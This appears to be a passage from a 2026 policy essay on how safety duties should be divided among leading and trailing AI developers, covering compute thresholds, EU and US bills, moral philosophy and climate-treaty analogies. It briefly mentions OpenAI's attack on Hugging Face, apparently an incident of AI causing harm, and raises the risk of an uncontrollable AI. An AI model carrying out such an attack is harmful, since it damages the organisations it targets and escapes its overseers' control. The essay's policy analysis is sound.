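Training Mistral Large 4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, judging by the chips Mistral used. Another three weeks of training before Mistral published the weights brought the total to at most about 3 × 10²⁵. That is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

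Moonshot is harder to classify. Training its Kimi K2 model, from July 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many total parameters. If its active parameters grew by the same factor and Moonshot trained it on twice as much text as K2, training took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Rule | Anthropic | Mistral | Moonshot |
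|---|---|---|---|
| EU basic duties | Yes | Yes | Yes, for models it offers in the EU |
| EU duties for systemic risk (above 10²⁵) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| EU Code of Practice (August 2025) | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| SB 53, basic duties (above 10²⁶) | Yes | No | Probably not |
| SB 53, large developers (also above $500 million) | Yes | No | Probably not |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | Yes | No | Probably not |

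CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. But the European Commission would find it easier to collect a fine from Mistral than from a Beijing company such as Moonshot. It could order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi from the European market, though people could keep using the copies they already have.

Mistral may not stay below the American threshold for long. If it expanded its computing power sixfold as planned and trained one model on all of it for the same two months, the training run would use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Mistral would then have to meet California's basic duties, and the remaining duties once its revenue passed $500 million.

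### What Congress is considering

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress that would go further than the state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
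| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into tiers. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to produce transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours. If it also had $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, it would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register as well. If those figures reached $5 billion and $10 billion, a licensed organisation would also have to assess it continuously. About five companies, surely including Anthropic, would be in this top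 tier. Mistral and Moonshot would probably owe nothing until they trained a larger model.

In that version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But only the organisations assessing the top tier would have to warn the Secretary about such a risk. A developer in a lower tier would report its own incidents, and no one would have to pass those reports on. The government would have the same power over leaders and followers but would learn much less about the followers.

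The MONITOR Act suits open-weight models better, because approval has to come before the weights are public. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the bill as a minimum standard that states may exceed. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models become more capable. The effect on followers would depend on whether the limit covered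 every developer's models or only the most capable ones.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. A developer six months behind today would normally pass the current frontier a full year before then.

### What compute and revenue miss

When legislators first set a compute threshold, it mostly covers the leading labs. Over time it covers more companies because chips get cheaper, but it also misses a growing number of dangerous models because better training methods reduce the compute they need. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take less than 10²⁶ in about two years and less than 10²⁵ in a little over four. A developer could then build a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 and have no obligations under California's compute threshold.

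Moonshot may already have done something close to this. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking, and if training it took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the main duties in California's and New York's AI laws don't apply to it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made this problem worse. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the regulator could raise the thresholds by rule. The Canary Institute wants the regulator to be able to lower them instead. Raising a threshold spares small companies from costly rules when large training runs become common, but only lowering it would catch cheap copies of dangerous models.

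Revenue thresholds protect companies that can't afford a compliance department, but they can also miss highly valued companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had a valuation of $32 billion and almost no revenue. Such a company could train a frontier model and owe only California's basic duties. The FRONTIER Act addresses this gap by counting spending as well as revenue, and by setting no minimum revenue for its lowest tier.

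Lower thresholds have drawbacks too. Sacks warned on November 30 that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ could burden smaller developers and give richer labs an advantage. This is a reason to match developers' duties to the danger their models pose. A regulator could require a few standard tests from every developer above 10²⁵ and impose the remaining duties only on those whose models score highly. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from 2025, would have counted performance on evaluations as well as compute and money, while exempting start-ups and very small companies. Regulators need some measure of performance to catch a small developer with a dangerous model, but an exemption based on revenue could still excuse that developer.

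### Four ways to share responsibility

Philosophers have developed several principles for sharing the burden of a common danger, mostly in debates about climate change and poverty. Under each principle, developers at different distances from the frontier would bear different shares of the burden.

One principle is that those who create a danger should deal with it. By this standard, Anthropic owes a great deal, because it built some of the first models able to break into company networks, and its progress pushes OpenAI and Google to hurry. Mistral's models have added little to the danger, since criminals can download stronger ones for free. But a company can also add to a danger through politics, and Mistral campaigned in 2023 to weaken Europe's rules for powerful models. Moonshot built its hacking model later than Anthropic did but made it available to everyone, so it has done more than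 Anthropic to spread the ability, even if it learned some of its methods from Claude.

Another principle, which Peter Singer argued for in 1972, is that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do so. Anthropic can do the most, because it has money, a large safety staff and access to models that no one else can study. This doesn't excuse other developers from taking measures within their means. Mistral could publish a safety framework with a few employees' work. Moonshot could have kept Kimi's weights private, though this would have been a real sacrifice because it had too few chips to serve all its customers itself.

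A rule that those who benefit should pay is less useful for deciding how developers should behave. Anthropic made a loss in 2025, so judged by profit it hadn't benefited at all, however dangerous its models were. Followers also benefit from the leaders' discoveries, including their safety research, without having done anything wrong. The rule works better for sharing costs. For example, governments could fund public testing through a fee on revenue, so that Anthropic paid more than Mistral for the same test.

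Under the last principle, what a developer owes depends on how much difference its restraint would make, and this favours followers most. If Mistral stopped training models, the frontier would advance at almost the same speed. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would soon reach the same capabilities, but Gan's race model suggests that one leading lab's restraint still lowers the danger noticeably. Withholding Kimi might have changed little, since a DeepSeek model did better on Moonshot's own hacking test. But Kimi was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's hacking test, so withholding it might have made more difference.

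### "If we don't, someone else will"

Both leading and trailing developers use this argument. Anthropic uses it to argue against pausing alone, and Moonshot used a version of it to defend publishing Kimi's weights, arguing that stronger closed models were already public.

A sacrifice that prevents nothing seems pointless, but the argument can excuse a whole group for a harm that none of its members could have caused if the others had refused. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes a difference, but Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

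He also defined the set as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently. Who belongs to it depends on the danger. If the danger is that someone builds an uncontrollable AI within the next year, the group includes the three leading labs and perhaps Meta and xAI, but not Mistral, which is too far behind to take their place in time. If the danger is that criminals can download a skilled hacking model, the group is Moonshot and any other developer about to publish one. Anthropic isn't in it, because it keeps its weights private.

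Very small contributions can matter too. In a 1975 article, Jonathan Glover described 100 bandits who each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No villager would notice a single missing bean, yet all the villagers lose their lunch. Mistral's pressure on the leading labs may likewise be too small to notice by itself but harmful when combined with pressure from other developers. If so, Mistral bears a small share of the responsibility for the race.

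Uncertainty weakens the argument further. Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that people who can't tell whether their act will make a difference should count the small chance that it will. Suppose a lab thinks its pause has a 5% chance of leading all three labs to accept a common rule and would otherwise achieve nothing. In Gan's model, a common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, so the pause would lower that chance by about 3.5 percentage points on average. That is a larger reduction in expected harm than most companies ever get the chance to make.

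The argument also undermines the case for staying in the race. If OpenAI would soon build whatever Anthropic doesn't, it would also soon deliver most of the benefits, such as new medicines. Anthropic can then justify continuing only by being more careful than the company that would take its place, or by making other companies more careful. Either could be true, but showing it requires evidence about Anthropic's conduct and influence, not about a rival's progress.

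A developer that is not leading can argue that someone else has already released a similar model. This is a stronger argument than saying a rival will release one anyway, because anyone can check what is available now but nobody can be sure what a rival will do. However, the comparison has to be with a model that is available in the same way. The EU's Code rightly exempts a model from its theft rules only if a better one is free to download. Moonshot, by contrast, compared an open model with closed ones, whose developers can still block a criminal's account.

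### Should safety-minded staff leave the leading labs?

Employees of the leading labs face the same question about their own jobs. Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. By a simple calculation of consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

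Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wrote in an open letter in the newsletter Transformer on October 8 that anyone who truly prioritises safety should leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' wish to ship the next model. He also rejected the claims that America must beat China and that each lab must beat the others, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely.

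Several people had already left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the race. Coxon told *TIME* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work safe. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains Benton's move to the evaluation group METR. Benton thinks that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

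People usually reply that influencing a company requires being inside it. Bengio partly agrees, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. They can also speak out without resigning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, somebody inside the company had to find the problems.

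Anthropic has long made a similar argument about itself, that leading in AI gives it influence in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it used this influence badly. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. A month later Amodei called for much stricter legislation, so the leaked draft may not have been Anthropic's final position. But the draft suggests that a company can gain influence and then use it to protect its business.

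Whether one person should leave also depends on how many others do. A lab can replace a single researcher, perhaps with someone less concerned about safety, so one resignation may achieve little beyond publicity. If most of a safety team left together, the lab would find it hard to test its next model properly, and might either delay the model or release it with fewer tests. Bengio doesn't settle which is more likely. He also has an interest in researchers leaving, because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, is looking for staff.

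Benton's choice avoids part of the dilemma, because an evaluator outside the company doesn't help build its models and can criticise it more freely. But the company still controls much of what outsiders may see. Laws that guarantee evaluators access, as the SAFE AI Act would for government evaluators, would therefore make it easier to leave a lab without losing influence.

Bengio's letter is addressed to staff at frontier companies, and the case for leaving is weaker at a developer further behind. A safety researcher at Mistral would work on a less dangerous model but have much more to improve, and might write the company's first public safety framework.

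### What the climate treaties can teach

Climate negotiators have argued for decades about how much latecomers owe. The UN climate convention of 1992 gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country must act, but rich countries must act first because they produced most of the past emissions and have more money. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for developed countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target.

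The principle fits AI in some ways, because the leading labs did the most to create the danger and are the most able to reduce it. A follower could reasonably ask them to slow down first, as developing countries asked Europe and America to cut emissions first.

The comparison with climate policy fails in other respects. Poor countries could argue that they needed energy to lift people out of poverty, and Mistral can't make a comparable argument on behalf of its investors. A country that produces 1% of emissions also causes roughly 1% of the warming, whereas a single AI developer can cause a disaster however careful the others are. If it publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people anywhere in the world can use them. A developer with a small share of the industry's computing power could therefore cause much more than a small share of the harm.

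Positions in AI also change much faster than countries' shares of emissions. The 1992 climate convention listed the developed countries by name. China was not on the list, and within about 15 years it was the largest emitter. A list of leading labs could be out of date within a few months, so rules for AI should depend on what a model can do rather than who made it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, may be a better example. It set the same goal for everyone but gave developing countries ten more years to reach it. Richer countries later created a fund to help them. AI regulators could likewise give small developers more time and pay for some of their tests. The extra time would have to be short, though, because a developer six months behind could reach a dangerous capability long before a ten-year grace period ended.

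### Which duties grow with capability?

Some duties depend on being first. A lab that trains the most capable model yet can't know what new dangers the model will pose, so it has to invent tests for abilities that no earlier model had. Followers can reuse those tests. A leading lab also learns of a danger before governments do, and they depend on the lab to tell them. California's law reflects this by requiring only the largest developers to report on models they use internally.

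The leading labs also have the greatest duty to slow down, because only they can delay when anyone first reaches a new level of capability. Moonshot has some of this duty too, because the leaders can't wait long if it keeps going. Mistral has less for now, but its duty would grow quickly if it caught up as fast as Mensch predicts.

Other duties depend on what a model can do, regardless of which developer reached that capability first. If someone uses Kimi to steal a hospital's records, the hospital is no better off because Claude could have been used to steal them five months earlier. Moonshot therefore has to test Kimi's hacking ability before release as carefully as Anthropic tests Claude's. In one respect Moonshot has less excuse for not testing, because the leading developers and government institutes have already worked out how to do it. A company as small as Mistral may struggle to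 afford the tests, which is a good reason to fund them publicly.

Being honest about safety testing takes almost no money or effort, whatever a developer's rank. Mistral can say which dangerous abilities it tested for and what it found, just as Google can name the outsiders who tested Gemini. If a developer hasn't tested for something, it can say so, and customers can decide whether to run the tests themselves. California forbids developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and there is no good moral reason for that limit.

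Moonshot and Mistral have a greater duty than Anthropic to take care with irreversible releases, because they publish their models' weights and so have to find any problem before release.
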